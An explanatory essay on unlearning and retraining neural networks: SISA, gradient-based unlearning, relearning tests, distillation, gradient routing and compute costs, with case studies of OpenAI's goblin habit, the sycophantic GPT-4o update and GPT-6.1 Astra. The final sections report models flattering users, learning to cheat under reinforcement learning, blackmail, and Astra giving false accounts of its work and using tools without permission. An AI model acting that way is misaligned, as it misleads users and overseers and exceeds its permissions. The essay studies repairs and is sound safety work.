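Suppose a company has 1,000,000 records in 20 shards of 50,000. To erase one record, full retraining has to process about 1,000,000 records in each pass through the data, and sharding reduces this to 50,000. Slicing saves more if the record arrived late. If it arrived a fraction $u$ of the way through the shard, the training before that point can stay. The early stages are cheap, because each stage trains on all the slices so far, so they account for only about $u^2$ of the cost. The company must repeat the remaining $1 - u^2$, which averages two thirds over all positions. For $R$ slices, the formula is

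$$\frac{2}{3} + \frac{1}{3R}$$

or 0.673 with 50 slices. Erasing one record then costs about as much as processing 33,700 records per pass, or 3.4% of full retraining.

The saving shrinks when many requests arrive together. With $N$ records, $S$ shards and $K$ requests in random places, sharding alone requires the company to process on average

$$N\left(1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{S}\right)^K\right) - K$$

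records per pass. In the example, that is 64% of the data for 20 requests and 95% for 60.

Bourtoule and colleagues measured a similar pattern. With 20 shards and 50 slices, SISA handled 8 requests on a dataset of purchases 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, it was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 requests. The share of photographs with the right category among the five best guesses fell by 19.45 percentage points, because each network had learned from a twentieth of the pictures. Starting from a network already trained on other pictures can reduce this loss. In one such test with ten shards, the loss was less than one point.

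SISA works well when a person wants a few records erased. An unwanted behaviour may depend on thousands of documents, and if these are scattered at random, every shard will contain some of them and the developer will have to retrain the whole model. Grouping related data in advance would reduce the retraining. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) explores versions of SISA that erase a whole category of images, using structured subsets of the data to limit retraining to parts of the model. However, this grouping requires somebody to predict, before training, which data may need to be erased.

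### Pushing knowledge out of a finished model

Most unlearning research on language models uses approximate methods, which need a "forget set" of examples of the unwanted knowledge and a "retain set" of examples of what the model should still know. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) compares three such methods.

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by changing the weights to increase the loss on the forget set. Used alone, it soon damages the whole model, because the loss can go on rising without limit as the probability of the right answer approaches zero. Gradient difference therefore adds ordinary training on the retain set:

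$$L = -L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha L_{\text{retain}}$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how strongly the method protects other knowledge. A second method, maximising entropy, trains the model on the forget set to give every token the same probability. This avoids the runaway loss because the target is fixed.

The third method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), disrupts the model's internal states instead of its outputs. Let $h$ be the activations at a chosen layer, $h_0$ the activations of the original model at the same layer, and $v$ a fixed vector in a random direction. RMU reduces

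$$\|h(x_{\text{forget}}) - v\|^2 + \alpha\,\|h(x_{\text{retain}}) - h_0(x_{\text{retain}})\|^2$$

Texts about the unwanted subject then produce a meaningless state that later layers cannot use, while other texts produce nearly the same states as before.

### Identical outputs from different weights

All three methods can make a model fail questions about the unwanted subject. That failure may be weak evidence that the knowledge is gone, as a network with two weights shows. Let the score for the right answer be $s = gk$, where $k$ represents stored knowledge and $g$ is a later weight that lets it affect the output. At first $k = 5$ and $g = 1$, so the score is 5. The developer then trains the network until the score is 0.

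The gradient on each weight is proportional to the other weight, so at first $g$ changes five times as fast as $k$. If the steps are small, $k^2 - g^2$ stays at its initial value of 24, so $k$ is still $\sqrt{24}$, or about 4.9, when $g$ reaches 0. The score is then 0, both gradients vanish, and training stops with the stored knowledge almost intact.

If somebody then trains the network to give the right answer again, the score changes at a rate proportional to $g^2 + k^2$, which is 24. In a fresh network with both weights at 0.1, the score is also close to 0, but this sum is only 0.02. The treated network therefore relearns 1,200 times as fast at the start, although the two networks' answers were indistinguishable before this training. A real network has many more ways to change, but the example shows why researchers measure relearning.

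A relearning test applies the earlier test of removal to knowledge. It compares how quickly the treated model learns the knowledge with how quickly a model that never had it does. For a large language model, that comparison would require pretraining a second model without that knowledge.

### Recovering facts by training on other facts

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided the need for a comparison model that had never learned the information. They applied unlearning to a set of unrelated facts, retrained the model on some of them, and tested it on the rest. Knowing the year of one event does not reveal the year of another, so if the model recovers answers it was not retrained on, they must have remained in the weights after unlearning.

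One definition of removal is close to exact unlearning. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 and the training data had given that year, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different. Formally, the weights and the answer should have zero mutual information. The definition applies only to facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

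Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B: gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. They then retrained the models on 628 questions and tested them on 157 others. For facts learned in pretraining, the treated models recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. Stronger unlearning did not help much. Even when RMU had reduced accuracy to 25% on knowledge the model was supposed to keep, much of the hidden knowledge came back.

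The 88% figure somewhat overstates the recovery, because guessing on these four-choice questions gives 25%. If the original model scored 60% (an invented figure), the treated model would have scored 88% of that, or 52.8%. It would have recovered 79% of the original model's accuracy above guessing, which still means most of the knowledge survived.

Deeb and Roger also tested unlearning on recently learned facts, after fine-tuning a model on random birthdays for invented people. The model recovered less than 35% of its original accuracy after gradient difference or training on wrong answers, though RMU again left most of it recoverable. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to reverse. The result comes from only one dataset, but it is another reason for caution about model organisms whose faults come from fine-tuning.

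In a further experiment, the researchers stored birthdays in one half of the model and suppressed them in the other. They fine-tuned only the first half of the layers until the model knew 98% of the birthdays, then froze those layers and applied unlearning to the second half. Accuracy fell to 35% on the unwanted birthdays and was 82% on the ones to keep. Retraining on some of the unwanted birthdays quickly raised accuracy to 83% on the others, which the early layers had stored throughout.

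The test can prove that knowledge survived, but not that it is gone, because restoring some facts might not restore the others if the method hid each one in a different way.

### Unlearned and retrained image classifiers

*From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) provides the comparison that Deeb and Roger lacked, using image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch. In the main experiment, the forget set was 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes from a collection of 50,000 pictures in ten categories. A network that had never trained on those 500 pictures classified slightly fewer than half of them correctly. Several unlearning methods lowered the original network's accuracy on them to about the same level, so by that measure the patch worked as well as retraining.

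The researchers then trained both kinds of network further on the other pictures, leaving out the 500. Accuracy stayed near 50% in the retrained network but rose to almost 100% in the networks treated with the weaker methods. These methods included SCRUB, which alternates between unlearning and ordinary training, and circuit breaking, which pushes a model's internal states for unwanted inputs away from their original values.

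The contrast appeared only with unusual pictures. When the 500 omitted pictures were typical or chosen at random, the retrained network still classified nearly all of them correctly, because it had learned to recognise ordinary aeroplanes from the thousands of other aeroplane pictures. Retraining without certain examples therefore removes only what the network cannot learn from the remaining data.

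Siddiqui and colleagues found that the distance between the old and new weights helped predict whether the forgotten pictures would return. The methods that failed had moved the weights very little. The researchers also tested mixtures of the old and new weights, as Brown and colleagues had done for edited networks. Accuracy dropped sharply in mixtures of the original and retrained networks, but not in mixtures of the original and SCRUB networks. This may be why further training could so easily bring back the old behaviour.

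The finding led them to some simple methods. One adds random noise to every weight and then trains on the retain set to repair the damage. Another rewards distance from the original weights during training. Both resisted relearning much better than earlier methods, including one designed for that purpose, but they lowered accuracy on new pictures. A repair that changes the weights only slightly therefore seems more likely to be temporary, at least for memorised pictures. However, these networks were small, and even a large change doesn't guarantee removal, since it could miss the weights that matter.

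### Leaving the knowledge out of pretraining

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) made the comparison in language models with 6.9 billion weights, trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They wanted models that knew little about biology that could be used in weapons. They used a public set of exam questions on related subjects as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge.

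The researchers used a list of keywords to flag documents that might be relevant. In the stricter version, they discarded all of these, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. In the other version, a small classifier reviewed flagged documents from the final stage and returned the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on tests of other knowledge.

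A model can score well above chance on the original exam without knowing any biology, because always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the questions right. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also used a format in which the model scores each possible answer separately and cannot compare them. In that format, the filtered models did no better than guessing.

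The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, a patch they applied to the unfiltered model through low-rank adapters at six layers. Before any further training, the two did about equally well. Circuit breaking was slightly better on multiple-choice questions, and filtering was slightly better when the model scored each answer separately.

Further training on ordinary encyclopedia text, unrelated to the unwanted subject, quickly undid the patch but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. When the researchers trained on the unwanted subject itself, the filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as the patched ones. Even so, 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the models' pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They think the shortage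 of good training material may be a greater obstacle.

Filtering did not stop models from using information supplied in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered well, even though they had no stored knowledge of the subject. The patched models did much worse on these questions, because circuit breaking disrupts the processing of the subject wherever the information comes from. Combining filtering with circuit breaking gave the broadest protection, but none of the defences held when the researchers combined further training with information in the prompt.

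A model with a search tool can look up what its developer left out of the training data, so such a system would need a patch or an outside filter as well as retraining on filtered data. O'Brien and colleagues also tried to make the models more ignorant of the filtered subject by adding documents with false information about it. This did not clearly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on questions about the subject, perhaps because even false documents taught them how such questions usually work.

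### Copying the behaviour into a fresh network

Filtering has to happen before pretraining, so a developer with a finished model can use it only by starting again. Lee and colleagues looked for an option between a patch and full retraining that would take less compute than retraining. They first asked how good unlearning could be if it matched outputs perfectly.

They trained a model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, with Korean as the knowledge to remove. A second model, the "oracle", learned only from the English text. They then used distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's probabilities for the next token. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities:

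$$\sum_t p_{\text{teacher}}(t)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(t)}{p_{\text{student}}(t)}$$

It is zero when they agree exactly. One student started from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both learned to imitate the oracle almost perfectly on English and Korean text.

When the researchers trained both students on Korean, the student that had started from the bilingual model relearned the language quickly. The other student was about as slow as the oracle. The researchers got the same result when they tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. The two students had the same teacher and nearly the same outputs, so the difference came from their starting weights. This is strong evidence that training a model to give the right outputs can leave unwanted abilities in place, even when those outputs come from a perfectly filtered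 model.

A developer with a real model has no oracle to copy. Lee and colleagues therefore applied an ordinary unlearning method to the bilingual model and distilled the result into a fresh network. The student kept the wanted ability and relearned the unwanted one much more slowly than its teacher, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. Because the teacher's outputs no longer show the unwanted knowledge, the student has little chance to acquire it. But the student also inherits the teacher's failures. On arithmetic, the unlearning method RMU left accuracy at 62% on the wanted skills and 6.8% on the unwanted ones, compared with 80% and 1.3% for maximising entropy, and distillation worked less well after RMU.

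Distilling into a random network still means training a whole network. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues damaged the treated model only partly and then used distillation to repair it. They called this method UNDO. If $\theta$ stands for the treated model's weights and $N$ for random weights, the student starts from

$$\theta' = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N$$

With $\alpha = 0$, the student is the treated model, and with $\alpha = \beta = 1$ it is entirely random. In the two-weight example, an $\alpha$ of 0.6 without noise would shrink the stored knowledge from 4.9 to about 2. The initial speed of relearning depends on the square of that number, so it would fall to $0.4^2$, or 16%, of its previous value. The wanted abilities also shrink, so distillation has to restore them.

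More damage made the models more resistant to relearning, but repairing them took more computing power. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computing power that retraining needed. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, while filtering requires a decision about every document. The saving in computation is modest, so this method is closer to retraining than to a patch.

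The results were weaker on Gemma-2-2B, a model that somebody might use in practice. In tests with weapons-related questions, UNDO slowed relearning but lowered general exam scores by an average of 4.88%, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they trained too little, since their distillation data was only 0.015% the size of the original pretraining data.

### Giving knowledge a place during training

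Developers can also train a model so that knowledge is easy to delete later. Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, reserves some weights for a subject the developer may want to remove. When a training example belongs to that subject, the method blocks or changes the gradients so that mainly the reserved weights learn from it. To remove the subject, the developer sets those weights to zero.

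In the earlier network with output $(w_1 + w_2)x$, ordinary training split the function equally between the two weights. If the developer instead blocks the gradient on $w_1$, training puts the whole function in $w_2$, which rises to 1. Deleting $w_2$ then removes the function completely.

The network can also tolerate some labelling mistakes. Suppose the developer misses a tenth of the relevant examples, so that $w_1$ learns from those while $w_2$ learns from all of them. Then $w_1$ moves a tenth as fast, and the two weights end at 0.09 and 0.91. Deleting $w_2$ still removes 91% of the output. If the developer filtered the data instead, the missed examples would stay in it and, with enough training, could teach the network the whole function. The 91% figure does not apply to large models, because they have many more ways for knowledge to leak into other weights.

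*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a study by researchers from Anthropic's fellowship programme and other institutions, introduced an improved version, selective gradient masking. The researchers first tested how well it tolerated wrong labels by removing one language from a model trained on children's stories in two languages. They then used it to remove knowledge of biology and compared the results with two data filters. The weak filter dropped only articles classified as biology, while the strict one also dropped medicine, chemistry and earth science. When the models performed equally well on the knowledge worth keeping, the one trained with gradient masking was worse at biology than either filtered model.

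Developers can confine knowledge of a chosen subject to reserved weights during pretraining, which counts against the idea that a network must spread everything it learns. But they have to choose the subject beforehand, so the method doesn't help with models that already exist. A fault discovered after release would probably lie outside the reserved weights.

### From knowledge to dispositions

A developer can leave out the training data for a language, a set of facts or a group of pictures. It is much less clear what to leave out to prevent a disposition such as deceiving users. O'Brien and colleagues raise this problem because two other groups, led by Maini and by Li, had filtered toxic and harmful text from pretraining data in 2025 with disappointing results. After safety training, their filtered models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues tested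 some of Maini's models and found that filtering did not consistently make them more resistant to further training.

Precise knowledge may come from a small number of documents, so a model trained without them has to learn it from scratch. Toxicity or a willingness to help with harmful requests needs no precise knowledge. A model may also need examples of bad behaviour to recognise and avoid it. This is a hypothesis drawn from a few studies with different filters and models, but the vision experiments are consistent with the part about precise knowledge. A network that had never seen certain ordinary aeroplanes could still classify them, because the rest of the data taught it how. Lies appear in novels, court reports, histories and accounts of card games, and a model trained without any of these would probably still learn from the remaining text that people sometimes say false things to gain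 an advantage.

Some dispositions do have a source that a developer can leave out. When a model learns to cheat because reinforcement learning rewards cheating, the source is a set of badly designed tasks. The developer can correct the tasks and restart from a checkpoint saved before reinforcement learning began. Slicing in SISA also restarts from an earlier checkpoint. If the fault began during reinforcement learning, the result would be close to exact unlearning. Restarting would not remove anything the model had learned during pretraining about cheating.

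Relearning tests also mean something different for dispositions than for knowledge. The best result anyone can expect from removing knowledge is a model like one that never had it, but a repaired model can resist emergent misalignment better than the original did. Training on insecure code misaligned the original GPT-OSS-20B far more than the copy repaired with PEARL. An untouched model can pick up a bad disposition easily because it has already learned how malicious characters speak and act. Returning a faulty model to that state would count as removal, but it would do little to prevent the fault from coming back.

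Distillation might help with a disposition that appears only under rare conditions. If the teacher's answers never show it, a student with random starting weights has little from which to learn it. But a disposition that shows in ordinary answers, such as flattery, would pass to the student with everything else the teacher demonstrates. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a teacher can also pass on a trait through apparently unrelated data, which they called subliminal learning, but that this generally fails when teacher and student start from different weights. UNDO's student keeps part of its teacher's weights, so it could be more likely than a fresh network to pick up traits this way. Lee and colleagues tested only languages, arithmetic and exam questions, not dispositions.

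## What retraining changes, what it costs and when it fails

In Lee and colleagues' distillation experiment, two students gave nearly the same answers, but only the one trained from random weights was slow to relearn Korean. The starting point can also affect how well a network learns what its developers want. Retraining from random weights may therefore be worth considering even when nobody is likely to bring the old behaviour back on purpose.

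### How the starting point affects the result

Suppose a network predicts an output from two clues:

$$y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$$

The correct output is always 1. In the original data, the first clue is always present ($x_1 = 1$) and the second is always missing ($x_2 = 0$), so training from zero weights raises $w_1$ to 1 and leaves $w_2$ at 0. The developer then corrects the data so that both clues are always present. The network already gives the right output, so its gradients are zero and further training changes nothing. A new network trained from zero weights on the corrected data ends with both weights at 0.5.

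Both networks fit the corrected data perfectly, but if the first clue later disappears, the old network outputs 0 and the new one outputs 0.5. The developer could have improved the old network without restarting training, by adding examples in which the first clue is missing. The old network would make errors on these examples, and gradient descent would raise $w_2$. Restarting helps here only because the corrected data contain no such examples.

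Ash and Adams, in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2019), compared image classifiers trained from existing weights with ones trained from random weights. They trained one network on half of a dataset until it fitted those pictures, then on the whole dataset. They trained another on the whole dataset from random weights. Both learned the training pictures almost perfectly, but the one first trained on half the data did worse on new pictures. This happened when labelled data were plentiful, but when data were scarce, keeping the existing weights helped.

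Ash and Adams's remedy, "shrink and perturb", multiplies every weight by a constant below 1 and adds a little random noise before training resumes. UNDO uses almost the same step to weaken unwanted knowledge. Ash and Adams suggest that the remedy works by balancing the gradients from old and new examples. If a classifier gives the right answer to an old example a score of 6, it assigns that answer a probability of 99.75%, and the gradient on the score is only 0.0025. If it assigns the right answer to a new example a probability of 50%, the gradient is 200 times as large. Multiplying the weights by 0.6 lowers the old example's score to 3.6 and its probability to 97.3%. This makes its gradient about 11 times as large, so old examples have more influence on later weight updates.

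This is not a reason to retrain a language model from scratch whenever the data change. A repair usually adds a few million tokens to a model trained on trillions, and with so little new data, starting from the existing weights is a great advantage. The experiment also used random halves of the same dataset, so it measured the effect of an early start rather than the effect of removing a fault.

### Faults that outlast their cause

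A fault in the early data can do harm that later training on good data does not repair. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Achille and colleagues trained a classifier on blurred pictures for some number of epochs (passes through the data), then switched to sharp ones. The longer they waited to switch, the less accurate the final classifier was. The network was most sensitive to blur at around 30 epochs, in the middle of its early phase of rapid learning. Blur introduced much later had little or no effect.

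Two other early faults, upside-down pictures and exchanged labels, hardly changed the final accuracy when Achille and colleagues corrected them later. This may be because blur deprives the first layers of fine detail that the later layers depend on, while an upside-down picture still contains all the detail. Many networks also train with ever smaller steps, which could make early errors hard to undo, but this is not the whole explanation because a network with a fixed step size showed a similar pattern.

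*Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) describes an experiment much like the example with two clues. The researchers split each picture into a left and a right part, which entered the network through separate pathways that joined later. They blurred one side at first, then removed the blur and trained for another 180 epochs. After even a short period of blur, units in the network carried information only about the side that had been sharp from the start. The lasting damage was greater in deeper networks.

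These results suggest that whether a language model needs an early restart depends on what was wrong with its training data. The data may have left out something that later learning builds on, or it may only have attached the wrong response to something the model can recognise. A habit of mentioning goblins looks like the second kind of fault, which would make an early restart unnecessary. However, small image classifiers are a weak guide to language models.

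### When a network becomes harder to change

A network can also become worse at learning without any fault in its early data. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. Dohare and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers on a long series of tasks, each requiring them to tell two categories of photograph apart. Accuracy on new tasks fell from about 89% early in the series to about 77% by the 2,000th, roughly what a network with no hidden layers achieves. They prevented most of the loss by continually resetting a small share of the least-used units to new random weights.

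*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports plasticity loss in GPT-style transformers with 5 million to 314 million weights, excluding token vectors. The models learned from text in several languages, and their performance on a separate Vietnamese task got worse after long training. The decline started later in larger models, but the delay grew more slowly than model size. If the delay grew with the square root of size (an exponent chosen only for illustration), a model 100 times as large could go through 10 times as much training before the decline started. A developer who also gave it 100 times as much data would still run into the problem.

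Loss of plasticity appeared even when the mixture of languages stayed the same, so abrupt changes of task are not its only cause. But the model had only 314 million weights, far fewer than a commercial model. A single repair also requires much less learning than thousands of new tasks, so loss of plasticity is a better argument against updating one model indefinitely than against repairing it once.

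Long pretraining may also make a model harder to retrain. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, after instruction tuning, which is further training to follow instructions. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse on several standard tests than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. The researchers attribute this to the weights becoming more sensitive to any change, including fine-tuning, as pretraining continues.

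A simple approximation shows how more pretraining can produce a worse final model. If a repair moves the weights by a distance $\delta$ in a direction unrelated to the model's other abilities, the loss on those abilities becomes roughly

$$L_{\text{after}} \approx L_{\text{before}} + \tfrac{1}{2}h\,\delta^2$$

where $h$ measures how sensitive the weights are. Suppose extra pretraining lowers the loss from 2.50 to 2.48 but raises $h$ from 10 to 20. After a repair with $\delta = 0.1$, the model with less pretraining has a loss of 2.55 and the other 2.58, so the advantage has reversed. With $\delta = 0.05$, the extra pretraining still pays off, at 2.505 compared with 2.5125.

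If large models are also this sensitive, that is a reason to keep repairs small. Retraining from scratch with the same long pretraining would make the new weights just as sensitive, so a checkpoint from earlier in pretraining might be a better starting point. It is unclear how far the result extends, because OLMo-1B was trained on about 3,000 tokens per weight, while for a model with 70 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens the ratio is about 214.

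### The price of a new start

A common rule of thumb puts the number of operations needed for training at

$$C = 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of tokens. The calculation forwards through the network takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward calculation of the gradients takes about four. For a model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, the rule gives

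$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 6.3 \times 10^{24}$$

Training all the weights further on 10 million tokens takes $4.2 \times 10^{18}$ operations. Retraining from scratch therefore takes 1.5 million times as much computation. This ratio depends only on the numbers of tokens, because the size of the model cancels out.

The table also includes a restart from a checkpoint in which the developer repeats only the reinforcement learning. The estimate for this restart assumes a million prompts, 16 answers to each and 2,000 tokens per answer. Each of these tokens takes about eight operations per weight instead of six, because the model must generate the answers before training on them. The last column assumes a chip that performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations per second.

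| Repair | Tokens processed | Operations | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 4.4 million |
| Repeating reinforcement learning | 32 billion | 1.8 × 10²² | 12,000 |
| Further training on a small repair set | 10 million | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | 3 |

At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the three runs would cost about $8.8 million, $25,000 and $6, counting only one successful run of each. Bengio and colleagues' figure of hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading system is much higher partly because developers also pay for staff, data, experiments and failed runs, and often train larger models. The $25,000 figure is probably too low for such a system, because generating answers uses chips less efficiently than training does and a leading company may do far more reinforcement learning than this.

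The developer also has to test the new model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company runs before it updates ChatGPT: automated tests of mathematics, coding and conversation, experts talking to the model, safety tests, and a trial with a small number of users. If a model might be dangerous, the company also tests whether it can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and people inside and outside the company try to make it misbehave.

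Ruling out a rare fault takes many test answers. If a model shows a fault in a share $p$ of its answers, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent answers is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident that the share is below $p$, the developer needs about $3/p$ answers without a fault, or 3,000 answers for a limit of one in a thousand. Checking 200 behaviours to that standard takes 600,000 answers, all of which must be graded.

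A patch also needs testing, but its developer can concentrate on behaviour close to the repair, at the risk of missing a side effect elsewhere. A model retrained from new random weights has no earlier test results of its own to rely on, and it may have new faults. If each of the 200 behaviours had an independent 1% chance (another invented figure) of becoming unacceptable in a new training run, the chance that at least one did would be $1 - 0.99^{200}$, or about 87%.

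### Why the goblins kept returning

Retraining also has to change whatever caused the fault. If the data and rewards stay the same, a new model will probably learn the same habit, even though it starts from different random weights. Mentions of goblins by OpenAI's models became more common over several generations for this kind of reason.

In November 2025, OpenAI first measured how often ChatGPT used the words "goblin" and "gremlin". Users had complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed the two words several times asked for them to be included in the investigation. Since the launch of GPT-5.1, "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more common, but nobody found this alarming at the time.

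The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that the creatures were concentrated in responses from ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt asked for playful language. This personality produced only 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so its responses contained, on average, about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

The prompt was only part of the cause. OpenAI compared answers produced during reinforcement learning for the same tasks, some with creature words such as "goblin" and some without. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with creature words higher, so OpenAI had been rewarding those words without knowing it.

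This reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet goblins also became more common without it, and by nearly the same proportion. The earlier formula for a trigger helps explain why. Let $t$ be 1 when the Nerdy prompt is present and 0 otherwise. For a rare behaviour, the probability is approximately

$$p \approx e^{\,w \cdot x + m t}$$

If training raises the shared part, $w \cdot x$, by $a$ and the Nerdy part, $m$, by $b$, goblins become $e^{a+b}$ times as common with the prompt and $e^a$ times as common without it. Goblins grew by nearly the same factor in both cases, so $b$ was close to zero. In this simplified model, almost all of the learning was in weights that every personality used, even though every reward came from only one of them.

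The habit then entered the training data. Developers often reuse a model's own answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples for GPT-5.5. It also found mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate, so a filter that deleted every example mentioning an animal would have removed good data.

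An invented example shows why a repair had to change both the reward and the data. Suppose the reward makes goblins 1.5 times as common in each generation of a model, and each generation learns from the previous one's answers. A goblin rate of 0.1% grows to 0.34% after three generations. Removing only the reward stops the growth, but the next model still learns from answers with the 0.34% rate. Filtering only the data returns the starting rate to 0.1%, but the reward then starts raising it again.

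OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. But GPT-5.5, which never offered that personality, mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 had. GPT-5.5's training had begun too early to benefit from the changes to the reward and data, so OpenAI relied on the instruction in the model's prompt. The company did not claim that changing GPT-5.5's weights would have failed. Its April 2026 account includes no goblin counts for a model trained after both changes, so it is stronger evidence about what caused the behaviour than about whether those changes fix it.

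### Choosing the stage to restart

The goblins came from both reinforcement learning and the examples used for supervised fine-tuning. Restarting just before reinforcement learning with a corrected reward would still have kept whatever the model had already learned from those examples. A developer should therefore go back to the latest checkpoint before every important cause. If only the reward was bad, that is the checkpoint before reinforcement learning, but if the examples were bad, it is the one before supervised fine-tuning. Removing unwanted knowledge learned in pretraining may require filtering the pretraining data and training again from the start.

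If the cause is unknown, the developer can test saved checkpoints to find when the fault developed. If the fault appears and then stays, testing the middle checkpoint shows which half of training to search next. Six tests are enough to find the first faulty checkpoint among 64. A habit that grows slowly, as the goblins did, has no single starting point, so the developer has to measure how often it occurs at each of many checkpoints.

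The first checkpoint that shows a fault may come long after the cause. A tendency learned in pretraining may not appear until post-training turns the base model into a chatbot. A developer who restarts from the last checkpoint that seemed normal could therefore reproduce the fault. To check, the developer can give that checkpoint a short round of post-training with different data and rewards. If the fault still appears, its cause probably predates the checkpoint.

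Even when an unwanted behaviour comes from pretraining, repairing it does not always require repeating the pretraining. Anthropic attributed one such behaviour, blackmail, to pretraining and reduced it without repeating that stage.

Cost often favours trying the later stage first. Let $c$ be the cost of repeating the later stage, $C$ the cost of retraining from scratch, and $q$ the probability that the cheaper repair works. Trying it first costs $c + (1-q)C$ on average, which is less than $C$ whenever

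$$q > \frac{c}{C}$$

With the figures in the table, $c/C$ is about 0.3%, so on computing cost alone, repeating reinforcement learning is worth trying even if it has only a 1% chance of success. This calculation leaves out the time and cost of testing, and assumes that the developer can recognise a failed repair, which is hard when training has suppressed the fault only in the tests.

### Withdrawing a GPT-4o update

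Sometimes the developer still has a good earlier version and can return to it without new training. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that was noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI says that besides flattering users, it confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

Like OpenAI's earlier updates, this one involved new post-training. It combined several changes that the company had tested separately. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

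Testing each change alone can easily miss an effect of this kind. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.25 points higher in reward than a flattering one, and three changes each reduce that gap by 0.1. After any one of them, the honest answer still scores 0.15 higher. After all three, the flattering answer scores 0.05 higher, and reinforcement learning starts to favour it.

The tests of the combined model did not stop the release either. OpenAI's checks before deployment did not test for sycophancy. The automatic tests looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' response. Repeating the post-training with the same checks could therefore have led to the same mistake.

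OpenAI completed the release on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI used the prompt change as a stopgap while it prepared a more complete repair, and it did the same a year later with the goblins.

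Restoring the old version removed whatever the update had added, including any improvements. It did not rid GPT-4o of sycophancy, a risk OpenAI had been discussing for some time. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it would also refine its training methods and system prompts to steer the model away from flattery. Going back can be quick, as it was here, when the fault is recent and the old version is still available. Because OpenAI replaced the faulty version within days, the case is not evidence that a patch would have failed.

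### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

In September 2026, OpenAI's internal tests showed that GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, was worse than its predecessors at following instructions. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, which relays an article in *The Wall Street Journal*, also reports that the model gave testers false accounts of what it had and had not done, and used outside tools and services without asking for permission.

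Along with the fault, the model had become less likely to stop before finishing a task, a problem OpenAI calls "model laziness". Digital Trends reported that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its limits while letting it push through obstacles. If the same training produced both changes, undoing it would bring back some of the laziness. A better reward would have to distinguish obstacles the agent should overcome from limits it should respect.

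OpenAI abandoned the release but kept the base model. Engadget reports that the company planned to use the same base for future versions of GPT-6, look for the root cause, and apply reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behaviour. OpenAI therefore decided to keep the pretraining before it had found the cause. This plan would work only if the cause lies in post-training or if post-training can make up for it. Because repeating the pretraining would cost more, the plan could be sensible even if it is unlikely to succeed. Neither of these news reports mentions any finding that a smaller repair was impossible.

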